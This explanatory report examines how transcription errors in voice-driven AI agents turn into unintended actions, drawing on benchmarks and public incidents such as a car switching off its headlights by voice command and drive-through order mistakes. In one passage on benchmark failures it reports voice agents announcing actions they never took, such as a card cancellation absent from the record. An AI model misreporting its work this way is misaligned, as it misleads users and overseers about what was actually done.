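# How transcription errors propagate into unintended actions by voice-driven AI agents

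## How a spoken command becomes an action

A voice-driven AI agent is software that carries out spoken requests by operating other software. For example, it can book a table, change the address on an account or freeze a bank card. Unlike dictation software, which produces text for a person to read and correct, an agent often acts before anyone checks the words. If it gets a word wrong, the result may be an order, payment or cancellation that the user never asked for.

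Such agents are now in ordinary commercial use. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of eleven current voice agents on simulated calls to a bank, reports that banks route card requests through voice agents and clinics use them for patient intake and reminders. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announced the release of a new voice model to outside developers in September, quotes a Yelp executive on the model's use for restaurant reservations and food orders by phone. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a vendor, Yuma, whose telephone agent identifies the caller, finds the order, asks for a spoken yes and then changes the address, cancels the order or issues a refund. The Yelp and Yuma accounts come from companies with a product to sell, so they are good evidence of what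 voice agents are now used for but weaker evidence of how well they work.

### From the microphone to the reply

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", but noise obscures the number and the assistant hears "fifty".

Along with the user's voice, the microphone picks up television, traffic, other people, and the agent's own speech from the loudspeaker. Filtering software removes as much of this as it can. The agent must also determine when to start and stop listening. A smart speaker runs a small detector that waits for a wake word such as "Alexa", while a telephone agent doesn't need one because it starts listening when the call connects. The end of a request is harder to detect because people pause mid-sentence. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes two methods. One waits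 for a period of silence, which is half a second in the sample configuration. The other uses a classifier to estimate from the words whether the speaker has finished, and waits longer after a sentence that trails off than after a definite statement. Either method can end the turn too soon. If a user says "fifty", pauses, and then adds "sorry, fifteen", the agent may stop listening before the correction because the request already sounded complete.

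The automatic speech recognition (ASR) system turns the recording into text. In the example, it writes "send a package to fifty Oak Street", a grammatical sentence with a plausible address. Many ASR systems can also supply a confidence score, but the text alone does not show any uncertainty.

A large language model receives that text along with the developer's instructions and a list of the tools it may use. If the request needs an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as `create_delivery(item="package", address="50 Oak Street")`. Here the function is right but the address is wrong. The call has no effect until an ordinary program reads it, checks its form and passes it to the delivery service. The service can reject an address that does not exist, but it has no reason to reject a real one. Finally, a speech synthesiser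 reads out a reply. If the reply is only "Your package is on its way", the user gets no hint of the mistake. Including the address gives the user a chance to object, but by then the order has already been placed.

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request that other components rely on. Changing "fifty" to "fifteen" is easy before this point, but afterwards someone has to cancel an order. The boundary need not fall where the user stops talking, because an agent can wait after that to resolve a doubt, or start preparing the action while the user is still speaking.

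### Word error rate

A transcription error is a word that the recogniser substitutes, drops or adds relative to what the user said. The standard measure of such errors, word error rate (WER), counts them against the length of the original:

WER = (substituted + dropped + added words) ÷ words spoken

The command "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" has seven words. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the word error rate is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. If it also drops "a" and adds "now" at the end, the rate is 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

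For a collection of recordings, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, calculate WER by dividing total errors by total words rather than averaging the sentences' rates. If the seven-word Oak Street request, with one error, is combined with a thirteen-word request with no errors, the pooled rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, while the average of the two rates is about 7%. Neither figure depends on which word was wrong, which is the simplest reason WER predicts harm poorly. The transcript "Send the package to fifteen Oak Street" also has a WER of 14%, but that parcel arrives.

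### Cascaded and audio-native agents

The chain above is a cascaded agent, which runs a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser in sequence. In an audio-native agent, the main model takes in the sound directly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of twelve voice agents on airline, healthcare and IT support tasks, divides audio-native agents into two types. Speech-to-speech models produce the spoken reply themselves, while hybrids write text that a separate synthesiser turns into speech.

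Both designs are commercially available, as is a mixture of the two. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, describes a chained pipeline, a single audio model that also operates the tools, and a full-duplex voice model (one that can listen and speak at the same time) with a separate backend for reasoning and tool use. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes one way to divide the work, in which the voice model emits a special delegation token when a request needs a tool. A text model then runs as many rounds of tool calls as necessary and returns text for the voice model to continue from. The makers of the big commercial systems do not disclose how their systems do this internally, so it is mostly unknown.

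Neither design is clearly better. Meyer and colleagues tested eleven agents. The seven cascades completed between 43% and 71% of their calls, and the four speech-to-speech agents completed between 51% and 67%.

In a cascade, the mishearing happens when the recogniser converts sound to text. Once the recogniser has written "fifty" for "fifteen", the language model has no access to the sound and can correct the error only from context, such as an address book with one entry on Oak Street. An audio-native agent has no such bottleneck, but it can still mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", and the error then first appears in the argument of the tool call.

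*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives evidence that some audio-native models do something close to transcribing. It compares an open model, Ultravox, with a cascade built on the same underlying language model. Given a question about a mountie at a subway, both mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. When Billa decoded Ultravox's internal layers, he found words of the transcript, and the model needed that internal text to do its tasks. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved much less like its matching cascade, so the result does not hold for all audio-native models. All the models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

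The two studies conflict on which design handles bad sound better. Billa mixed the recordings with babble as loud as the speech. His strongest cascade lost at most 4.2 points of accuracy, while the audio-native models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of the tests. Bogavelli and colleagues found roughly the reverse. A French accent cut the cascades' task completion by 10 points on average but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any speech-to-speech model. Café noise lowered the cascades' scores by 10 points and the speech-to-speech models' by 4. For agents that act, the second study deserves more weight because it used newer systems and scored finished tasks, whereas Billa scored answers to classification questions. But it tested only three speech-to-speech models, one accented voice and one kind of noise, so it supports little more than the claim that speech-to-speech models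 are less fragile in these conditions.

Audio-native systems also tend to use text at some stage. In OpenAI's single-model design, a separate recogniser produces the written record of what the user said, and one of the company's own examples reads "I had otoo accident". The log may therefore contain "fifteen" when the model acted on "fifty", or the other way round. In the design with a separate backend, an application that supplies its own has to work out the task from transcripts, which OpenAI warns may contain mistakes. Such an agent acts on transcribed text, as a cascade does, even though it handles the conversation as audio.

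### Lookups and write actions

The effect of a misheard word depends first on the kind of tool that receives it. A lookup only reads information, while a write action changes something in a database or in the world. The bank agent in Meyer and colleagues' test has two lookups, one to find a customer and one to find a card by its last four digits. Its three write actions change a card's status, request a replacement and update a delivery.

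If a voice agent mishears "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty", the harm depends on the request. A delivery order would leave a parcel on a stranger's doorstep. If the user had only asked whether a parcel was due, the agent would report on the wrong house and the user could ask again. OpenAI's prompting guide makes a similar distinction in its default advice, which is to run a low-risk lookup as soon as the request is clear but get the user's agreement before changing an account or taking a payment.

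A lookup often selects the record that the next write action changes, so a transcription error in a lookup can cause a change to the wrong record. One wrong digit can open the wrong customer's account, which can also disclose that customer's details to the caller.

Reversing a write action does not make it harmless. Under the scoring scheme of Ivry and colleagues, an agent fails the task if it orders a delivery to number fifty, hears the user's objection, then cancels and reorders correctly. It reached the goal, but it also placed an order the user did not want. Likewise, an unintended action is any executed action that differs from what the user asked for, even if someone later undoes it.

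### Why older assistants ran smaller risks

The 114 hotline in *VISAGENT* (2026) previously relied on recorded prompts, keypad menus and human operators; its replacement lets callers say what they need in their own words. Slot-filling spoken dialogue systems came between these two stages. A parcel service of that kind would keep a short form with a house number, a street and a day, and ask for whatever was missing. If it transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty" and then asked for the day, the user could answer "no, fifteen". The program would overwrite that one field, and it would not place an order until the form was complete.

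Earlier voice systems limited the damage from a misheard word because they could perform only a few operations, each with a few values, not because they transcribed speech more accurately. Xu and colleagues note that representing these operations and values explicitly also made a wrong intermediate decision comparatively easy to inspect. A language model with many tools can choose among dozens of functions, compose their arguments freely and make several calls before it replies to the user. By then, a misheard house number may be on a shipping label, in a charge and in a message to the recipient.

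Correcting an error in the next turn is also less reliable than it was. When a user interrupts an agent with a separate backend, the agent stops speaking, but OpenAI cautions developers that the backend work continues unless the application cancels it. A user who says "No, fifteen" can stop the speech while the original order still goes through. No study cited here compares old and new systems directly, so the case for greater exposure to errors rests on newer systems taking more kinds of action with fewer natural stopping points beforehand.

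### Other causes of a wrong action

When a parcel goes to the wrong address, the agent may have misheard the command, but four other faults can cause the same complaint or a very similar one.

| Cause | What people said | What the transcript reads | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription error | User: "fifteen" | "fifty" | Order to 50 Oak Street |
| Waking when not addressed | One person to another: "send a package to fifty Oak Street" | The same words | An order nobody gave the agent |
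| Obeying a bystander | User: "fifteen". Someone else: "no, fifty" | Both, correctly | Order to 50 Oak Street |
| Misinterpreting correct words | User: "fifteen Oak Street" | The same words | Order to the Oak Street in another town |
| Claiming an action that never happened | User: "fifteen" | "fifteen" | No order, though the agent announces one |

Only the first row describes a transcription error, so this report discusses the others only where they combine with it. Acting too early belongs with the first row because, if the agent places the order before the words "sorry, fifteen" reach it, the text it acted on lacks words that the user said.

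The other faults are common enough to distort any count that lumps them together. Wang and colleagues gave a small language model perfect transcripts of 594 requests, and it failed to choose the correct action for 17.7% of them. False claims are rarer but well documented. Among 1,290 failed checks, Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 in which the agent's account contradicted or went beyond the record of its actions, including 14 in which no tool activity supported the claim. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but the record showed a single replacement request and no cancellation.

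Even when a recogniser transcribes every word correctly, the agent can still act on speech meant for somebody else. OpenAI advises developers to give the model a tool that does nothing, which it can call when it picks up a television or a side conversation. Ivry and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which voice assistants mistook another speaker's interjection for a correction by the user.

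People confuse these causes partly because they occur together. A noisy room makes a false waking, a second voice and a misheard number all more likely, and an agent that wakes by mistake may then garble the conversation it overhears into a command. The causes are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because a log that keeps the text but not the audio, and does not identify the speaker, shows "fifty" whether the recogniser made an error, a bystander interrupted or the user misspoke. Ivry and colleagues point out that even when an agent fails on a noisy recording, the noise may not be the cause. To find out, a tester has to run the same request through the same agent with clean audio and compare the results, which is possible in a laboratory but seldom possible after a customer complains.

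## Cases in which a misheard command led to a wrong action

### The Lynk & Co headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, was driving on an unlit highway in China when someone inside asked it to turn off the reading light. The car switched off its headlights too. When the owner asked by voice for them to be turned back on, the system replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The car then hit a roadside barrier. Dashcam footage of the crash spread on Weibo. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, notes that the occupants seem to be talking normally right after the crash, though their condition is unclear.

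The company responded within a day. Mu Jun, whom Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* identifies as deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales arm, confirmed the incident on 26 February and apologised. He also announced a software update, which the company had already sent to cars over the air. The driver of a moving Z20 can now turn off the headlights only by hand. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) adds that Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, though some experts thought it should have.

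The evidence that a voice command turned off the headlights is unusually good, since it includes both a video and the manufacturer's confirmation. The cause is poorly documented, and no source shows that the transcript was wrong. Caixin blames a voice recognition system that "misinterpreted" the command, which could mean that the system misheard a word or misunderstood it. In Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), industry expert Zhang Xiang blamed both "voice-recognition and logic-control" but didn't give the text that the system had produced.

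Reports differ even on the spoken words. Global Times gives them as "turn off the reading light". Internet Info Agency (2026) gives "turn off all reading lights", which it says the system took to mean all the vehicle's lights. If the second version is right, omitting the word "reading" from the transcript would have been enough to produce a dangerous command. But the recogniser may equally have transcribed every word correctly, and the software that interprets the text may then have selected the wrong lights. The published evidence does not show whether the case belongs under transcription errors or misinterpretations of correct words in the classification above.

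Other owners soon showed that a car could make this mistake without mishearing anything, by telling their own cars to "turn off all lights". According to Internet Info Agency's (2026) summary of these tests, Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 obeyed while driving, a Tesla prompted the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's cars required the gear selector to be in Park. Ismail, citing the website CnEVPost, reports that cars mostly blocked commands that named the headlights, but that some models accepted a vaguer command about all the lights. This suggests that the makers of those models had blocked particular phrases, when they needed to block any command that would turn off the headlights while driving.

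Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) calls the missing protection a "safety gate", a check on the car's speed, the time of day and whether the car is moving before the command takes effect. Owners of other models from the same brand told Gasgoo that their cars already refused the command in Drive. Z20 owners had noticed the flaw before the crash, and some worked around it by pulling and holding the high-beam lever. Gasgoo also reports that a passenger triggered the command by accident, whereas in most other accounts the driver asked for it. Lynk & Co's update adds the missing check, which works whether the error is in the transcript or in its interpretation. Less than two weeks earlier, Chinese regulators had published a draft rule requiring physical controls for essential functions.

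Nobody has explained why the system rejected the request to turn the headlights back on after it had carried out the dangerous command to turn them off.

### The Portland recording

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, reported that her family's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker running the assistant Alexa, had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the family's contacts. Amazon did not dispute this. Its statement, which Fortune (2018) printed in full, describes the following sequence:

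1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", so the Echo woke up.
2. It took what came next as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. It spoke that name, followed by "right?", and took another piece of the conversation as the answer "right".

WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* counts at least five misunderstandings in a row, though Amazon's statement lists only four.

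The Echo had a fairly strong safeguard by the standards of the time. It asked two questions, the second of which was an explicit confirmation. But the people in the room did not know that it was listening, so nobody answered either question, and the Echo could mistake other speech for a confirmation as easily as for a request. Amazon said that it was "evaluating options" to make such a sequence less likely, but did not name any.

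The Echo's first error was to wake when nobody was addressing it. It then probably made transcription errors, since Amazon says that the device "heard" a request to send a message in a conversation about something else. The last step is less clearly a transcription error, because people often say "right" to each other and one of the speakers may really have said it. If so, the Echo recognised the word correctly but wrongly treated it as an answer to its own question.

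Amazon called the incident "very, very rare" but gave no number. Each of the four errors made the next more likely. Once the Echo has woken by mistake, it processes a continuous conversation that was never meant for it, and once it has asked for a name, it tries to match whatever comes next to a name. If each error had one chance in 100 on its own, the whole sequence would therefore happen more often than once in 100 million opportunities, which is the rate for independent errors. WHYY also mentions a man in North Carolina who said a year earlier that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent.

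Amazon's account is somewhat credible because the company could inspect its own records and was admitting a failure. But no outsider could check it, since Amazon released neither the audio nor the transcripts.

### Accidental activation

Researchers have studied the first step in the Portland case, the accidental trigger, most directly. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy? (2020)* tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers for such triggers, which are sounds that wake an assistant when nobody has said its wake word. The researchers used everyday material such as television shows and news broadcasts. They also built a method for finding likely triggers, starting from a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the speech sounds in each word.

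The method uses a Levenshtein distance to compare the sounds of a candidate phrase with those of the wake word. Like word error rate, this distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it counts them in individual speech sounds and gives some changes more weight than others. A phrase at a short distance from "Alexa" is a good candidate for waking an Echo. Researchers had earlier found that "cocaine noodles" could pass for "OK Google".

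The researchers found hundreds of accidental triggers in total, enough to show that false waking is a general weakness of these products and not peculiar to one household's Echo. The count doesn't measure how often a speaker wakes by mistake, which depends on how often people near it say the triggering phrases. A false waking leads to a wrong action only if something resembling a command follows.

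A single misheard phrase can be enough to cause a wrong action. In March 2018, two months before the Portland case, Echo owners complained that their speakers were laughing unprompted. Amazon told Fortune (2018) that, in rare circumstances, Alexa could mistakenly hear "Alexa, laugh". This is the clearest transcription error among the public cases because the company identified the phrase its system had wrongly detected. Amazon disabled that phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is longer and so less likely to be detected by mistake. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so that owners would know what the device had reacted to.

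Mishearing may not explain every complaint. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) points out that Amazon did not explain how the mishearing happened, or why some owners heard laughter when nobody had spoken. One owner told Fortune that the sound was not Alexa's usual laugh.

### A punch combination and an emergency call

In January 2023, news outlets reported that about 15 police officers had gone to a gym in Sydney and asked for a boxing instructor named Jamie Alleyne, while several ambulances waited outside. Alleyne was with his first client of the morning and did not know why the police had come.

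Hetzner (2023), in *Police raided a gym after Apple's Siri misheard a personal trainer's words*, reports the explanation given by Alleyne, the trainer. His tight boxing mitts seem to have pressed the button on his Apple Watch that wakes Siri, the voice assistant. He then shouted a punch combination, "1-1-2", and the watch called 112, which is an emergency number in Australia. The next sounds on the line were punches landing and Alleyne saying "Good shot". The gym's owner told Business Insider that the police were responding to a report of shots fired. They could find the gym because the watch had automatically sent its location.

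By Alleyne's own account, Siri heard him correctly, although both outlets say it misheard him. He said "one, one, two", and his watch dialled that number. The call happened because Siri activated when he wasn't addressing it. The person who answered apparently mistook the sounds of a boxing lesson for a shooting.

Neither report mentions a confirmation question or a countdown before the call, or any change by Apple afterward. Either safeguard would carry a risk, because a person who needs an ambulance may be unable to answer a question, and a delay could be fatal. The only remedy on record came from Alleyne, who said he would advise staff not to wear their watches while training.

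Almost all the evidence comes from the gym. Alleyne found the call on his watch, along with a message from health officials about the ambulances, and both support his story. Apple and the ambulance service did not immediately reply to Business Insider. The theory about the mitts is a guess by Alleyne and his employer.

### Drive-through orders

From 2021, McDonald's and IBM tested a system that took drive-through orders by voice. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* reports that the test covered 100 restaurants in the United States. In early 2023, a customer named Ren Adams wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke. Fortune (2023) describes a screenshot in her TikTok video that shows nine large sweet iced teas, a large Diet Coke and hash browns. Another customer, Madilynn Cameron, asked for water and vanilla ice cream and found two sides of butter and four packets of ketchup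 on her order. When she tried again for the ice cream, the system asked which toppings she wanted. She answered "None, nothing, nada!" and got a caramel sundae.

The order screen was the safeguard in these cases, and it partly worked. Both women saw the mistake before they received any food, so Adams abandoned the order and Cameron drove away. The system had still added items they had not asked for, which makes these unintended actions, but the damage was a lost sale and some embarrassing publicity.

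Videos of an order screen show what the system did but give almost no evidence of why. In Adams's order, the recogniser could have misheard a number, the ordering software could have added the same tea repeatedly, or the microphone could have picked up somebody else. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* lists customers' posts reporting that the system took orders from nearby cars, an error that belongs under obeying a bystander. Unnamed sources told the broadcaster CNBC that the technology struggled with accents and dialects, so transcription errors very likely explain some of the complaints. They are a poor explanation for another video, in which the system keeps adding chicken nuggets while the customers laugh and tell it to stop.

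McDonald's did not comment on the incidents or the system's accuracy. NACS's *McDonald's Ends AI Experiment at Drive-Thrus* cites a CNBC report that accuracy was in the low-to-mid 80% range and that the system needed at least 95% to be viable. If accuracy means the share of orders that were entirely correct, roughly 15 to 20 of every 100 orders contained a mistake, and the target would have allowed up to five. But the figure might refer to individual items, and either way it would combine speech recognition errors with every other kind.

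McDonald's told restaurants to switch the system off by 26 July 2024. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) describes a new system, ArchIQ, which takes orders, tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window, with a US rollout starting in 2027. Weighing should catch missing items, but it can't catch a misheard order if the software compares the bag with that same order, because nine teas entered by mistake would still match the expected weight.

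### Medical questions

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study in which 54 native English speakers asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. Each participant received two medication problems and one emergency for each assistant. They read a description of the problem, handed it back and asked about it in their own words for up to five minutes, then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each answer could have caused.

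Participants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those decisions, 49 could have caused some harm, including 27 that could have caused a death. Nobody acted on the decisions, so the harm ratings are for hypothetical choices.

Those numbers do not measure mishearing. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail and sorted them into 13 types of error. They blamed the user alone in 20 cases, the assistant alone in 13 and both in 11. Only one of the 13 types mentions misrecognition, and it contains a single case. A participant asked Google Assistant what to take for a hangover and heard advice about cramps and misoprostol, a drug unrelated to hangovers. The participant chose an over-the-counter painkiller, which the judges thought could have severe consequences.

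That count of one case is too low. In one of the emergencies, an elderly man grabs his chest and collapses. A participant told Siri, "I saw a guy walk down and hold his chest and fell down." Siri searched the web for "I saw a guy Watertown in old is Jensen found out". Nine of the 13 spoken words were wrong or missing, a word error rate of 69%. The participant then asked a simpler question, "What should I do if a guy falls down?" Siri transcribed it correctly and returned advice on falls. The participant decided to keep the man still and press a clean rag on any bleeding, a plan the judges rated potentially fatal.

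Bickmore and colleagues accurately filed this case under users who leave out information after an assistant fails them. The initial failure was a transcription error, which caused harm indirectly because the user then dropped the word "chest" in order to be understood. Anyone looking only at the final question and answer would miss the error, because the final question was transcribed perfectly.

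Another participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain, and asked how much alcohol would be all right on a night out. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and named it "chronic back pain one". Siri said what it had done, which gave the participant a chance to notice the error, but the participant took this as an answer and concluded that it was safe to drink until ten. This is the only one of the study's published examples in which the assistant took an action instead of just giving information. The study classes it as wrong information in response to a correct question. The participant never said the word "one", so Siri may also have misheard something, but the study does not include Siri's transcript of the request.

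Siri also displayed the words it had recognised, which made some participants trust it more. It still accounted for 27 of the 49 potentially harmful decisions. Siri led to more of these than Alexa largely because it gave people something to act on, whereas Alexa failed in 92% of its tasks. Even so, Bickmore and colleagues conclude that showing users the recognised text is not enough to prevent harm.

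The study is weak evidence about current assistants, which are more than eight years newer, and its tasks were deliberately too hard for the assistants of the time. It probably understated the problem even then, because the researchers excluded non-native speakers after a pilot found extremely high misrecognition rates among them.

### No denominator and few logs

These cases don't help much in estimating how often a misheard command leads to a wrong action. An estimate requires both the number of commands people give and the number that go wrong, and companies seldom publish either. The study by Bickmore and colleagues does give a total, but it is a total of difficult questions that researchers wrote for a laboratory.

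A restaurant chain, Checkers & Rally's, has come closest to supplying an error rate from ordinary use. *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the chain takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month with voice AI, and that the orders needing a crew member to step in have fallen by half since January. Without the starting figure, the current level can't be calculated. Interventions are also only a rough measure of errors, because staff may step in when nothing has gone wrong and won't step in when nobody notices a mistake. At this volume, even a system that got 99% of orders right would get 11,000 wrong every month, and hardly any of those errors would be reported in the news.

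The cases that get published are strange, frightening or funny. Somebody filmed the headlights going out and the order of nine teas, and the police came to the gym. When an agent books a table for the wrong Thursday, there is no video, and the customer may well assume he made the mistake. Published cases therefore show what can happen, but they provide almost no evidence about which errors are common.

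To establish that a transcription error caused an action, an investigator also needs the audio, the transcript and the command that the software issued. No company published all three for any of the public incidents above. The unpublished transcript from the Lynk & Co crash would show whether the recogniser dropped a word. Companies have legitimate privacy reasons for withholding such records, and may have legal ones too. Lei Wen, a lawyer whom Gasgoo interviewed about the crash, said that the owner could sue both the manufacturer and the seller if the fault amounted to a product defect. A published log might settle whether it did, and could count against the manufacturer.

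## How speech recognisers get words wrong

The public cases seldom show the recogniser's output. Laboratory tests do, because researchers have the recording and a correct transcript to compare with the output.

### Sound and expectation

A recogniser chooses words on two grounds: how well they fit the sound, and how likely anyone is to say them. The traditional way to combine the two is to multiply two probabilities:

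score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

A speech recogniser scores each possible sequence of words by combining two probabilities. The first is the probability of the sound if the user said those words. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the recogniser learns from large amounts of text and transcribed speech. The words with the highest score go into the transcript.

Suppose a user says "send a package to fifteen Oat Street" and slightly blurs the last consonant of "Oat". With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

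| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Likelihood of the text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat Street (spoken) | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| Oak Street | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The audio matches "Oat Street" three times better than "Oak Street", but "Oak Street" is a hundred times more common, so its combined score is about 33 times higher. The resulting sentence looks correct because the part of the score that caused the mistake, which measures how common the wording is, is also higher for text that reads well.

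A very clear recording could prevent this error, but only if the sound favoured "Oat" by more than a hundred to one. Noise pushes that ratio towards one to one, so the recogniser chooses the likelier text more often. Recognisers still need the preference for likely text, because "their" and "there" sound the same and only the context separates them.

In modern recognisers, a single neural network usually learns both parts together. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes one design for live speech. An encoder summarises the sound in steps of 80 milliseconds, and a predictor summarises the text written so far. A third component combines the two into a probability for each possible next piece of a word, and the recogniser writes the most probable piece or waits for more sound. The model in the paper uses at most about one second of later sound for each choice. Each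 piece it writes becomes context for the next choice, so one wrong word can make another more likely.

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives a real example from a recogniser of this type. In a recording with bursts of noise added, the speaker mentioned "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur", and the recogniser wrote "other things about her that look like a". Apart from the missing last word, a reader would have little reason to suspect this transcript, unlike Siri's "Watertown" transcript of the collapsing man, which was obvious nonsense.

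### Errors that matter in a command

"Fifteen" and "fifty" differ only near the end, and both make a plausible house number. Context therefore doesn't help the recogniser choose between them, and it must rely on a small piece of sound that noise can hide. Recognisers still do well on numbers overall. In *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), 19 systems preserved an average of 93.7% of amounts, dates, times and other numerical values in 300 recordings of people dictating workplace messages. No study cited here measures how often recognisers confuse "fifteen" with "fifty".

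If a surname or drug name was rare in a recogniser's training data, the recogniser gives it a low probability and tends to write something more common. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested whether voice agents could obtain values from a caller, and counted a success only if the agent got the value right in all three attempts. Agents succeeded with 46.7% of phone numbers but only 3.3% of invented names and 1.7% of medications. An agent would get these scores if its chance of being right on each attempt were about 78% for phone numbers and 26% for medications. These figures cover the whole agent, including any questions it asked, so the recogniser isn't responsible for every failure. Still, phone numbers are easier to recognise than drug names because they use only ten digits and have a predictable length.

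Spelled codes cause trouble because many letter names rhyme, such as B, D, P and T, and the earlier letters of a random code don't help predict the next one. Even a recogniser that gets each letter right 98% of the time gets a whole eight-letter code right only about 85% of the time. Punctuation is harder still. In Baumgartner and colleagues' test, the median system preserved 63% of email addresses and 47% of web addresses. Some of these failures are missing symbols rather than misheard words. A speaker who says "double dash dry dash run" wants the computer option `--dry-run`, so a transcript that reads "dry run" fails.

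A negation can be a single short word, so losing it barely changes the WER but reverses the request. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't cancel my order", the remaining words still form an ordinary command. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, in which "no I can" became "no I can't". Neither that paper nor any other study cited here reports how often this happens.

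Losing the end of an utterance can also leave a complete but different command, as when "cancel the order if it hasn't shipped" becomes "cancel the order". One cause is software that decides which parts of the audio contain speech and discards the rest. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, ran OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on whispered English with and without such a filter. The filter raised the word error rate from 10.1% to 51.4%, because it removed much of the speech before recognition.

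A recogniser that receives an incomplete recording may complete the sentence itself. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in the middle of a sentence or word and scored only the words that remained. Six of seven systems had an English word error rate between 10.6% and 15.3%, and the seventh reached 38.1%. They warn that an agent could receive "delete all" when the audio contained only "delete".

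Short commands are difficult even when nothing is missing. On English utterances of fewer than six words, the same seven systems had WERs between 38.7% and 73.9%. These rates are high partly because one wrong word in a one-word command counts as a 100% error rate. Tay and colleagues also suggest that short clips give recognisers little sound to work with, and that developers often remove them from training data. Many spoken commands are this short, so accuracy on long sentences is a poor guide to how well a recogniser handles "stop" or "next".

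### Words nobody said

Sometimes a recogniser adds whole phrases with no basis in the recording, an error that researchers call hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues made it widely known in *Careless Whisper* (2024), for which they ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. In one, a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper got most of that right, then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." A second run of the same recording produced a different recipe.

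About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. Of those, 38% included something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the researchers found candidates by comparing two runs and so missed any invention that appeared identically in both. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, compared with 1.2% for the control group. Longer pauses may explain some of the difference, since recordings with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to produce inventions.

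By December 2023, an updated Whisper added text that was not in the audio for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which an earlier version had done so. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable errors when they ran the same recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other suppliers, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could easily miss recordings on which the other systems would fail.

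Later work found the problem in other companies' systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) used noise recordings that should produce no text, but four comparison systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of them. *HALAS* (2026) found that every recogniser it tested invented text when transcribing natural, unaltered speech, and classed a substantial share of these errors as severe. In Tay and colleagues' test, 20.5% to 38.5% of the transcripts of very short English utterances counted as hallucinations.

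Estimates of how often Whisper produces text when nobody is speaking vary widely. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of recordings, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report 86.9% for the same version on their own set of recordings. Neither figure predicts how often a deployed agent would transcribe words nobody said, because that depends on the sounds around it and on whether other software removes those sounds first.

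The text Whisper invents for non-speech audio often consists of repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of video subtitles. "Thank you for watching" is unlikely to trigger an action, but "okay" could be mistaken for consent if the agent has just asked a question.

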